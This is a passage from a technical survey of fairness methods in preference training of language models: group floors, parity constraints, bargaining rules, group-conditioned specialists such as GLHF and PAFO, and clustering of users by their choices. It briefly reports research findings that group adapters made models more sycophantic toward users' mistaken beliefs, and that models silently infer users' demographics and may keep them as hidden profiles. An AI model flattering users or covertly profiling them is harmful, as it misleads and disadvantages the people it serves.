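3. Search for a λ at which the estimated reward just reaches the raised floor.

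If the error bound holds, the group's true average reward is at least J. Before searching, the algorithm checks the model that always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward for the group. If that model's estimated average reward doesn't exceed J + ε, the algorithm reports that it can't certify the floor and returns no model.

The extra caution lowers the main population's reward. In the three-answer example, an ε of 0.05 raises the floor from 0.60 to 0.65, and group 1's reward drops from 0.673 to 0.638. Halving ε takes about four times as many comparisons. Extra labels from the protected group are more useful than extra labels from the main population, because errors in the protected group's reward matter much more. With the same ε for both groups, the main objective loses at most about 0.10 from errors in group 2's reward and at most about 0.001 from errors in group 1's.

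The certificate requires each group's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards that are linear in a known, fixed set of features. The comparisons must cover those features well. The developer must also know which choices came from the protected group and how often each prompt occurs, and be able to calculate the model's average rewards exactly. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that exact calculation is a substantial assumption for unrestricted text.

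The error bound can also be too wide to use. In its simple form, it includes a factor of roughly e^(2B), where B is the maximum length of the vector of reward weights. The fitted length in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment was about 116, so the bound would reach its cap of 2B, or 232, while the reported average scores were all between −2 and 0. The experiment used the ordinary search for λ, not the certified version.

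Even a valid certificate covers only an average over the group's prompts. With the floor at 0.60 in the three-answer example, 31% of the model's answers are still group 1's favourite, which is worth nothing to group 2. A group could also average 0.60 with 0.90 on cookery questions and 0.30 on health questions. The floor doesn't protect a member whose tastes differ from the rest of the group's, and it may fail if people start asking different questions. Wei and colleagues explain that a limit on every possible answer is hard to enforce with neural networks, so researchers usually limit the average instead.

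### Parity constraints

A parity constraint limits the gap between groups instead of setting a minimum for each. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) apply such constraints to the reward model. For each group, they calculate the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people chose. Training fits the recorded choices while keeping the gap between these averages within a set tolerance, again using multipliers that rise while a constraint is violated.

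They test three versions of the constraint. Demographic parity compares the groups' overall averages. Equalized odds compares the averages separately for pairs the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. The version they call counterfactual fairness compares groups within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. They also bound the remaining gap, and the part of the bound due to limited data shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smallest group's size.

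The reward models were trained on PRISM, a preference dataset that records raters' backgrounds. The main test was BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. The table gives bias scores (lower is better) on ambiguous questions, where the right response is that the answer is unknown.

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
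| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy on these questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 percentage points. These changes are relative to the original language models, not to reward models trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data. BBQ measures stereotypes about the people described in a question, not whether different groups of users like the model's answers.

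Parity can leave every group worse off than ordinary training would. Take the earlier pair of equally large groups that both prefer the first of two answers, one by 95 to 5 and the other by 55 to 45. If a shared reward model predicts that people choose the first answer with probability q, the average probability it assigns to the chosen answer is

- 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) for the consistent group
- 0.55q + 0.45(1 − q) for the divided group.

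Ordinary training sets q at 0.75, which gives 0.725 for the consistent group and 0.525 for the divided group. The two figures are equal only when q is 0.5, where both are 0.50. Perfect demographic parity therefore produces a reward model that scores the two answers equally, although both groups prefer the same one. A language model trained on that reward would keep writing the first answer 50% of the time, instead of 75%. Allowing a gap of 0.10 between the groups raises the limit on q to 0.625. Giving the reward model each user's group doesn't solve the problem, because the divided group's figure can't exceed 0.55 and parity would hold the consistent group to the same level.

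A model can also score high on fairness while serving every group poorly. *APPA* (2026) trains models on preferences held by separate groups and measures how closely the models' answers match survey responses from different countries. Before training, the models already scored about 0.94 on a fairness index, but the worst-served country's alignment score was 0.66 to 0.72. After training, the fairness score was about 1.00 and the worst-served country's alignment score was 0.81 to 0.84.

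The case for parity is strongest when a trait shouldn't affect the result. Choi and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot whose advice may depend on a user's age but not on gender. If men and women ask the same question and both want a correct explanation, a gap in quality is unfair even if both groups are better off than before. A floor of zero gain would let that gap grow, as long as neither group fell below its starting level. Parity also doesn't require preserving a group's existing advantage.

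A developer can combine the two by requiring every group to do at least as well as under the reference model and then limiting the gap between them. In the three-answer example, setting λ to 1 meets both requirements, and each group gets 0.643. Meeting both may be impossible if one group does much better than the other under the reference model and the other can't improve enough to bring the gap within the limit.

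### Bargaining over the gains

Setting a minimum for each group doesn't determine how the groups should share any improvement beyond it. In bargaining theory, each party has a fallback, the result it gets without an agreement. Han and colleagues treat groups as the parties and the baseline predictor as the fallback. In preference training, the fallback would be the reference model.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes three classical ways to choose an agreement. The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain, as lowest-gain training does. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which corresponds to the relative-improvement objective. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains.

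In the previous section's option table, model Y gave groups A and B gains of 0.02 and 0.15, and model Z gave them gains of 0.15 and −0.02. The three solutions result in different mixtures of Y and Z.

| Bargaining solution | Share of Z in the mixture | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 43% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Nash | 36% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 30% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

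Neither group loses under any of these rules. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both stay the same if one group's rewards are rescaled. Han and colleagues point out that under the Nash solution, giving the developer a wider choice of models can leave a group worse off. With two groups, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids this if the wider choice doesn't change the other group's best possible result.

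Two methods for language models use ideas from bargaining theory but don't use the reference model as the fallback. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) maximise the product of the groups' rewards after adding a constant that makes them all positive. They note that the choice of constant can change which model wins. Suppose the reference model gives two groups rewards of 0.4 each, one new model gives them 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 each. The products for the new models are 0.18 and 0.25, so the equal model wins. Adding 1 to every reward changes the products to 2.28 and 2.25, so the model that halves the second group's reward wins instead. If the method multiplied gains over the reference model and allowed only models under which no group loses, it would select the equal model whatever constant was added.

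*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) starts from the Kalai-Smorodinsky idea that parties should have higher priority if they give up more by joining a shared plan, compared with the plan each would have chosen alone. Finding those individual plans takes a lot of computation, so the method instead gives more weight to parties whose requirements are harder to satisfy. It sets the weights once for each request, before scoring any answers, so they don't change if a party ends up below its starting level.

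## Giving different groups different answers

Floors and bargaining rules divide the benefits of one shared model among groups. If the model is given a user's group, it can answer each group differently, which removes part of the conflict. Brodkey and colleagues give a simple case with two equally common types of user and two possible answers. One type values the first answer at 1 and the second at 0, and the other type does the reverse. Without information about a user's type, a model could give each answer half the time, for an average value of 0.5 to both types. It could also give one answer 70% of the time, which would give one type 0.7 and the other 0.3, but the average across users is 0.5 whatever the mix. With that information, the model can give every user their preferred answer, for a value of 1.

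A model that gives different groups different answers is called a group-conditioned policy. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can train for each one separately. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, no group then does worse than under the reference model, because training for each group could always keep that model. GR-DPO also puts the group in the prompt, but it targets only the group with the highest loss. Conflict remains when a user belongs to several groups that want different things, or when members of the same group disagree.

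### One specialist per group

A 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to at least three groups, and the model has to give her a single answer. A developer could train a separate model for every combination of memberships, but six overlapping groups allow up to 64 combinations, and many would have few members. Brodkey and colleagues propose Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which trains one "specialist" per group and mixes the specialists for each user.

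GLHF works on a single prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers. A specialist is a set of probabilities over that list and must stay within a fixed KL distance of the reference model. Each person in the training data makes only one choice:

1. Average the specialists of all the person's groups, using the specialists' current weights. This average is the current policy for that person.
2. Show the person two answers, one drawn from the current policy and one picked at random from the rest, and record the choice.
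3. In each of those specialists, raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. If this takes a specialist outside the KL limit, move it back.
4. Raise the weight of any specialist that gave the chosen answer better odds against the rejected one than the current policy did. Lower the weight of any that gave it worse odds.

The final model averages the policies from all the rounds.

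Each update gives the chosen answer a score of q/(p + q) and the rejected one −p/(p + q), where p and q are the current policy's probabilities of writing the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose a user belongs to two groups, women and everyone, whose specialists have equal weight. The women's specialist writes answer a 30% of the time and b 20%, while the general one writes a 10% and b 40%. The current policy for her averages the two, so it writes a 20% of the time and b 30%. She chooses a, so a scores +0.6 and b scores −0.4. The women's specialist has an average score of 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.10. With a step size of 0.1, its weight grows by 1%, and its probabilities move to 31.5% for a and 19.0% for b. The general specialist has an average score of −0.10 and loses 1% of its weight.

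GLHF learns only from choices and group memberships. It doesn't need to know how large the groups are or how reliably people choose.

### What the guarantee covers

The central result is about comparisons. Take any fixed mix of answers within the KL limit as a rival to GLHF's model. The rival's margin in group g is the probability that a member prefers its answer minus the probability that the member prefers GLHF's. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rival's margin in any group exceeds

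8 · √(RH / n_g) + 8 · RH / n_g.

Here n_g is the expected number of choices from group g, and R is the number of candidate answers minus one. H grows with the KL limit and with the logarithms of 1/δ and the number of groups.

The reference model is one of the permitted rivals, since its KL distance from itself is zero. So no group prefers it to the trained model on average by more than the error term, and this holds for all groups at once, even if they overlap. With enough data, the trained model's win rate against the reference model is therefore at least about 50% in every group.

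With four answers, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, a group must supply about 190,000 choices to bring the error term down to 0.1, which would still let the reference model win 55% of comparisons. For a group with 435 choices, the error term is 2.6, which guarantees nothing because a margin can't exceed 1. Adding groups has less effect, since naming 600 instead of six increases the error term for a large group by only about 40%.

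Even with unlimited data, winning comparisons doesn't guarantee higher welfare, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. Suppose three quarters of a group value one answer at 0.4 and another at 0.6, while the rest value them at 1 and 0. If k, the parameter for how reliably choices follow these values, is 4, the second answer wins 52% of comparisons, so GLHF will always write it if the KL limit allows. If the reference model wrote each answer half the time, the group's average welfare falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the welfare of the quarter who prefer the first answer falls from 0.50 to zero.

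Brodkey and colleagues limit this kind of loss by bounding each group's distortion, the ratio of the best fixed mix's welfare to the trained model's. As the data grow, every group's bound approaches the bound on population distortion under Nash learning, which is 1.08 at k = 1 and 2.07 at k = 4. No method can guarantee a smaller factor for a group if membership reveals nothing about people's tastes. Since the reference model can't beat the best fixed mix, a group keeps at least 92% of its original welfare at k = 1 and 48% at k = 4. The guarantee weakens as choices become more reliable because a slight preference then produces nearly the same choices as a strong one.

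The bound is much better for groups whose members agree. Let D be the average welfare members would get from their individual favourites minus the welfare of the best fixed mix for the group. With unlimited data, the group's welfare falls short of that best mix by at most D × (distortion factor − 1). If all members share a favourite answer and the KL limit lets the model write it every time, D is zero and the group's welfare can't be lower than under the reference model. In the example with the dissatisfied quarter, D is 0.15, so the group's welfare must be at least 0.39. The general factor of 2.07 would guarantee only 0.27.

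A guarantee for overlapping groups also gives little protection to people outside the overlap. Suppose three equally common types of user all value one answer at 1 and another at 0. The developer names two groups, one with types 1 and 2 and the other with types 2 and 3. A model that gives only type 2 the good answer delivers half the possible welfare to each group but only a third to the population. Adding a group that contains everyone extends the guarantee to the population average.

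### Coffee drinkers and simulated readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, a public dataset in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over (483), women (759), people who rated their own coffee expertise between 1 and 4 (815), parents (767) and people who mainly work from home (1,424). Among the 375 set aside, the tastes of older people, women and less expert respondents were opposed to those of the population as a whole.

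The researchers rescaled the ratings to a scale of 0 to 1 and treated them as welfare. They then simulated one choice per person, always in favor of the higher-rated coffee. The reference policy served each coffee a quarter of the time, and the KL limit of 0.5 allowed a trained policy to serve one coffee up to about 73% of the time. In each run, they trained on nine tenths of the respondents and measured welfare on the rest.

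A second study used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined its ratings to create 1,497 artificial respondents, again in six overlapping groups. The table gives the distortion of the worst-off group in each run, averaged over runs.

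| Policy | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained reference | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both kinds of population-wide training raised average welfare but left several groups, including the worst-off one, worse off than under the untrained reference policy. GLHF with six groups had lower estimated distortion than the reference in every group. Both policies are measured against the same benchmark, so all six groups gained. Worst-group distortion under GLHF was 0.042 lower than under the reference (95% interval 0.032 to 0.052) and 0.202 lower than under Nash learning (0.151 to 0.253).

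Loosening the KL limit from 0.05 to 1 reduced worst-group distortion from 1.110 to 1.072 for GLHF but increased it for both population-wide methods. Under Nash learning, loosening the limit helped the population as a whole but hurt the older, female and less expert respondents.

The results for the sky answers were different. The reference policy produced the two wrong answers a third of the time, and the personas rarely liked them best, so even population-wide training helped the worst-off group. GLHF's distortion was below 1 for three of the six groups, one of which was the whole population. This is possible because GLHF can give different members of a group different answers, as in the example with two opposed types, and so do better than the best fixed mix for that group.

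In the main runs, the simulated choices always followed the ratings, which made k infinite. The theory gives no finite welfare bound in that case, so the low distortion is an experimental result. It persisted at k = 4, where distortion on coffee was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. But when choices were very noisy (k = 0.5 or 1), a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse than the reference for its worst-off coffee group.

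Both studies test a much smaller problem than training a language model, since the policies chose among four coffees or six fixed answers to one question. The researchers also picked the groups partly because their tastes differed from the population's, and none of the competing methods was given group membership. The results show that group information is valuable, but not that GLHF uses it better than other methods would if they had it.

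### Using groups only in training

GLHF needs to know a user's groups whenever it answers. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, try to keep the benefit of specialists without that requirement. Their method, Pareto Fairness Optimization, trains a reward model in three steps:

1. Train a reward model on everyone's choices. Since the majority dominates the data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
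2. Continue training copies of it on each minority group's choices to produce minority specialists.
3. Start from a minority specialist and train a single model on all the choices. For each pair, the model learns to match both the recorded choice and the reward difference given by the specialist for that user's group.

The finished model sees a learned code for the individual user and examples of the user's past choices, but no group label.

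The researchers simulated all the users. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users weighs the scores of ten existing reward models differently, and the minority is the 15% whose choices the other users agree with least. Of the 500 users in DSP, 60% prefer an academic writing style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of three minority styles. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

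| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no user information | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| With user information | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with extra weight on minorities | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO raised minority accuracy over the pooled model by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 points on DSP, while majority accuracy rose or stayed almost the same. Most of that improvement came from giving the model information about the user. PAFO itself added less than 5 points on each dataset, which on Personal-LLM is 14 more correct pairs out of 300. User information doesn't always help, since two other personalised methods had minority accuracy of 50.3% and 34.0% on Personal-LLM, both below the pooled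 model.

The specialists did 8 to 12 points better than PAFO for minority users, so a developer who knows a user's group can still get considerably better results by using that information. The same specialists did much worse for majority users, so sending someone to the wrong specialist would give them much worse results.

Zhao and colleagues describe PAFO as a Pareto improvement, but their baselines are other reward models trained on the same choices. The experiments didn't train a language model on PAFO's rewards, so they can't show whether any group's answers improved on the reference model's. The theory doesn't guarantee an improvement either. The proof assumes that a specialist always gives the recorded choice at least as much probability as the model being trained, which won't hold for every pair. It then shows that the update is roughly a non-negative mix of the groups' gradients,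 which can still hurt one group when the gradients conflict.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* takes a simpler approach, Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), which sorts raters into three clusters by the answers they preferred and fits a separate reward model to each cluster. The data were 971 comparisons from the 60 scripted raters described earlier.

| Group | One reward model | One per cluster |
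|---|---|---|
| First group called a minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group called the majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second group called a minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Accuracy rose for all three groups, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However, each group had 20 raters, so neither "minority" was smaller than the "majority", and the imbalance can't have come from the number of raters. The single reward model was also a weak baseline, less accurate overall than random guessing even though the raters were fairly consistent. Both methods used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on numerical summaries of the texts. The experiment supports modelling opposed preferences separately when fitting rewards, but it included no policy training and so gives no evidence about the answers users would receive.

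### Comparing rewards with the group's own history

Personalized GRPO, from Wang and colleagues at Apple, trains the language model itself. Ordinary GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others in its batch, while Personalized GRPO uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards in the user's preference group. If every answer in a batch gets a reward of 1, GRPO gives none of them a training signal. For the same batch, if the group's past rewards were all 0 or 1 and averaged 0.3, Personalized GRPO gives each answer a signal of about 1.5, so the model learns from a result that is unusually good for that group.

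Wang and colleagues motivate the change with an example of three groups whose answers succeed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Under GRPO, the average strength of the training signal is 0.6 for the easiest and hardest groups and 1.0 for the middle one. But normalising by each group's long-run success rate gives the same three figures, so the example doesn't show why the method should help minorities. The two methods differ when prompts within a group vary in difficulty or when a batch is unusually good or bad.

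In the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B was given a user's profile and the films they had watched, and picked the next film from four options. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorted users into ten groups by age, gender and occupation. With Personalized GRPO, the model picked correctly 75.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% with GRPO, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 11.3 percentage points instead of 12.5. The benefit may be smaller, because another four-option test in the same paper gives accuracies of 65.8% and 63.8%. A competing method that infers users' hidden tastes averaged 75.3% but had a gap of 23.2 points.

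For book reviews and music descriptions, an AI judge preferred Personalized GRPO's text to GRPO's in every group. Across two judges and three versions of the instructions, the overall win rate was 67% to 75% for books and 50% to 56% for music. These comparisons show an advantage over GRPO, but they don't establish that every group gained over the starting model. For films, a smaller accuracy gap and a higher average don't rule out a loss of accuracy for one of the groups.

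### When the label is wrong

Personalising by group can harm the groups it is meant to serve. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) studies prediction models that use traits such as sex and age, and discusses two conditions that should hold for every group. Rationality requires that each group does at least as well with the personalised model as with a generic one. Envy-freeness requires that no group would do better by claiming to be a different group. If the generic model is the reference model, rationality means that no group loses.

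*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tests both conditions for language models. It used DPO to train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of 13 US demographic groups. On survey questions where groups' most common answers differed, the starting models picked a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. The group's own adapter raised this to 40.6%, while another group's adapter lowered it slightly, to 28.0%. On average, then, groups did better with their own adapter than with the starting model or another group's adapter.

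By these figures, even unreliable labels would raise average agreement above the starting model's, as long as more than about 9% of users got the right adapter. But the average would hide losses among users who got the wrong one. The adapters also changed how readily the models flattered users or deferred to their mistaken beliefs, so a group could get answers closer to its opinions but worse advice. These changes differed between groups even though the test questions contained no information about who was asking.

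A deployed model may also guess a user's group label without telling them. *DAIQ* (2025), which tests whether models infer demographic traits from the wording of a question, warns that stored guesses can become hidden profiles that users can't inspect, correct or opt out of. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) looks for such guesses by asking the model for, say, books representing people from the user's background and checking which groups the answer mentions. Wang and colleagues recommend that users be able to see their assigned group, change it and turn personalisation off.

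### When members differ from their group

Even a correct group label can be a poor guide to a person's views. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models profiles of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The profiles covered age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. The models then predicted each person's answers to 55 survey questions.

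Having the profile raised the average correlation with people's real answers for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. In 55% to 83% of cases, these five models' answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. The answers of a randomly chosen group member would be closer about 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest correlation with people's answers (0.617), and its answers were also the most often closer to the group's typical answers (83.2%).

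Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable when the model has only a label to work from. If all we know about a person is their age, education and similar traits, we make the smallest errors on average by guessing near the middle of the group. These answers can still be better for most members than answers that ignore the group. Members with unusual views lose out, and a group average won't show it. GLHF has the same limitation, as shown by the quarter of the group whose welfare fell to zero.

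More information about the individual reduces the pull towards the group. Replacing the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments lowered the rate from 80.8% to 32.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 83.2% to 71.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Most models' correlation with people's real answers also fell slightly. In a test with 80 real conversations, the pull fell similarly for three of four models. These experiments changed only what the model read, so they don't show how preference training on group labels would affect the pull.

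### Less data for each group

Dividing users into more groups makes the members of each group more alike but leaves fewer choices per group to learn from. Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the number of groups in the film experiment.

| Number of groups | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 75.2% | 8.5 points |
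| 10 | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| 20 | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| 30 | 74.7% | 16.9 points |
| 50 | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

Accuracy changed little between 5 and 20 groups and fell slightly beyond 25, while the gap almost quadrupled between 20 and 50. Wang and colleagues attribute this to groups with too few examples. Measurement probably contributes too, since smaller groups have noisier scores and extreme scores are more likely when there are more groups.

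How well the groups are divided matters as well as how many there are. With ten groups, replacing 75% of the labels with random ones left average accuracy at 73.9%, still above ordinary GRPO, but widened the gap to 18.7 points, compared with 12.5 for GRPO. A developer who checked only average accuracy would conclude that poor labels were better than none.

GLHF limits the problem by using each person's choices to train the specialist for every group that person belongs to, so overlapping groups share data. Choosing informative comparisons also helps. In the sky study, pairs with one answer drawn from the current policy led to about the same worst-group distortion after 674 choices as random pairs did after roughly 1,350. But GLHF's error term depends on how many choices each group supplies, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest groups.

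## Protecting groups that are unlabelled or mislabelled

GLHF can protect a group only if the developer knows who belongs to it, but most preference datasets record only a prompt, two answers and a choice. Even with good labels, a guarantee for a group's average can hide losses among some of its members. A developer who doesn't know that a subgroup exists also can't add it to the list of protected groups.

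A developer without usable labels can use demographic data instead, infer groups from people's choices, or train against unfavourable reweightings of the data without defining any groups.

### What demographic labels predict

People often differ in what they like in AI answers in ways that demographic questions don't record. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates users' preferences from their choices between answers. Among equally accurate answers, users differed most over links, emoji and tables. The paper estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers.

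Users' preferences vary somewhat with their demographics. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed over 7,500 conversations between people and language models, and found that users under 45 gave lower ratings than older users to toxic answers and to answers containing personal stories. Ratings also varied with users' attitudes. Those who wanted AI to reflect their own values gave higher ratings to answers that showed curiosity and lower ratings to answers with reasoning and nuance.

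For other questions, demographics are weak predictors. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) tried to predict employees' attitudes from their age, gender, education, job level and employment type. These details helped predict job satisfaction but hardly helped at all with stress, and they were of limited use for most of the attitudes tested.

Language models can also misuse an informative label. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) added facts about human annotators to prompts and measured how well the models' labels agreed with the annotators' own, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one test, adding gender raised Llama's agreement only from 0.347 to 0.350, and adding every attribute at once lowered every model's agreement. In another, a simple linear classifier did better with age than with any other attribute, yet adding age to the prompt cut Gemma's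 agreement from 0.248 to 0.152. So groups may still differ in their judgements even when demographic prompting doesn't improve agreement.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows for variety inside each group by generating several viewpoints for every demographic profile and averaging the resulting survey answers. Its predictions of national opinion had 8% to 26% less error than those of an earlier method that used a single distribution for each broad community. The new method also uses finer groups, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the extra viewpoints contributed.

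### Clustering people by their choices

If a dataset records which choices came from the same person, a developer can look for groups in the choices themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues do this before the worst-group step of MaxMin-RLHF, using a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories:

1. Decide how many groups to look for, and start with one reward model for each.
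2. For each user, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to the user's recorded choices. Assign the user to the model with the highest product.
3. Refit each reward model on the choices of the users assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose a user has made ten choices, and one reward model gives each choice a probability of 0.7 while another gives each 0.5. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.028 for the first model and 0.001 for the second, so the user is assigned to the first. Standard EM would instead split the user's data between the models, 97% to 3%, which keeps some of the uncertainty about which model fits the user.

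In the test with Tulu2-7B, the algorithm had sorted all 60 training users correctly after the fourth iteration. Conditions were close to ideal, since half of the simulated users wanted elementary-level answers and half wanted PhD-level ones, everyone in a group followed the same instruction, and the researchers set the number of groups to two.

Real groups agree about many answers, which makes them harder to separate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits mixtures of Bradley-Terry models to choices made by language models. In tests on data generated from known mixtures, the method failed to recover the mixtures when there were many components with similar scores, and when noise dominated the choices. The result of EM can also depend on the starting models. Even a successful clustering may miss the division that matters. If people disagree about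 length in every conversation and about medical caution in one conversation out of fifty, the algorithm will probably sort them by length.

### How many choices each person must make

When each person has made only a few choices, clustering assigns people to groups largely by chance. In the opening example, 80% of users prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer short ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 73% of the time. The table assumes that the algorithm already has the correct reward model for each group and only has to assign the users.

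| Choices per user | Users in the wrong cluster | Majority users' share of the "minority" cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% |
| 3 | 18% | 46% |
| 9 | 7% | 22% |
| 21 | 1% | 4% |

Errors fall quickly as users make more choices. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) derives a similar exponential decline for people who give numerical ratings. But the speed of the decline depends on how consistently users pick the kind they prefer. If they did so only 55% of the time, about a third of them would still be misplaced after 21 choices.

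Many public datasets are at the top of this table. For example, LM Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Its January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*).

Measuring how strongly people feel takes more choices than sorting them into types. Aiyer and Shao ask how often each person must repeat the same comparison before a developer can rank models by average welfare. A simple method needs a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average welfare between two models. Their better methods need a number proportional to log(1/Δ), and they prove that no method can improve on this. One of them scores a person's W wins out of d repeats as

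(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)).

On average, this score approaches the person's true reward difference as d grows, but it takes longest for strong preferences. In the earlier example with an offensive answer, nine in ten users preferred it by 0.5 and the rest rejected it by 10.5. Someone who rejects it every time gets a score of only 1 after one comparison and 1.5 after two. For the offended tenth to outweigh the others, their score must exceed 4.5, which takes 51 repeats. The theory also assumes that every repeat is an independent choice, but a person asked the same question 51 times will remember their answer.

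Even two choices per person are useful if they are linked. In the offensive-answer example, single anonymous choices couldn't distinguish the divided population from a uniform one in which everyone mildly prefers that answer. But if each person were asked twice, 35% of the divided population would choose it both times, compared with 31% of the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and add a correction to the DPO loss. In a small simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured a middle option, while the corrected version favoured the options with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate, and it targets the population average without identifying any group.

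### Asking people to rank three answers

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, introduce EM-DPO, which combines EM with DPO to infer hidden user types and train a policy for each type at the same time, without separate reward models. They argue that choices between two answers may not provide enough information to identify the types, and that people should compare three answers instead.

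Asking people to rank three answers can reveal divisions that single pairwise choices miss, because a ranking links several comparisons made by one person. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, while everyone in a second population is indifferent and ranks at random. Every pair of answers splits both populations 50–50, so single pairwise choices can't tell them apart. Rankings can, because b never comes first in the divided population but comes first a third of the time in the indifferent one.

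Most comparison tasks force people to choose even when they are indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether recorded disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or the absence of any clear preference. A clustering algorithm that mistakes arbitrary choices for real preferences would create a group that nobody belongs to. Shirali and colleagues point out that EM-DPO is not guaranteed to find the right types, and that the types can be identified only under additional assumptions.

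### Wrong labels and small groups

Mislabelling does most harm to small groups. Suppose a developer labels the users in the opening example but gets 10% of each group wrong. Only 3% of the users labelled as the majority are then really minority users, but 31% of those labelled as the minority are really majority users. The "minority" choices favour short answers 59% of the time instead of 73%, and a model trained on them writes short answers 67% of the time instead of 88%. The majority's model hardly changes. Real errors may also be uneven. *DAIQ* found that when language models guess users' demographics from their questions, the errors are not symmetric, so one group may lose far more members to another than it gains from it.

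Even with correct labels, a small group has little data. Errors shrink only with the square root of the number of choices, so a group with 1% of the data has about seven times the error of a group with 50% (√50 ≈ 7.1). In a dataset of 10,000 choices, a preference shared by about half of a group's members would have a standard error of 5 percentage points for the 1% group and 0.7 for the 50% group. The true error is larger if a few people made most of the group's choices, because 100 choices from five people sample only five members of the group.

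To close this gap, the developer would need 50 times as many choices from the small group. They could recruit more of its members if the data were labelled, but otherwise they would have to collect 50 times as much data from everyone, or 500,000 choices.

Clustering makes the problem worse. If a group makes up 1% of users, a random sample of 60 people has a 55% chance of containing none of its members. Even in a much larger sample, slightly more than half of the cluster meant for this group would be people from outside it, given 21 choices per person and the 73% consistency assumed above.

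### Robust training without labels

Distributionally robust training avoids the need to identify anyone. It looks for the model with the lowest loss under the least favourable version of the training data:

min over π of max over Q of E_Q[loss], where distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

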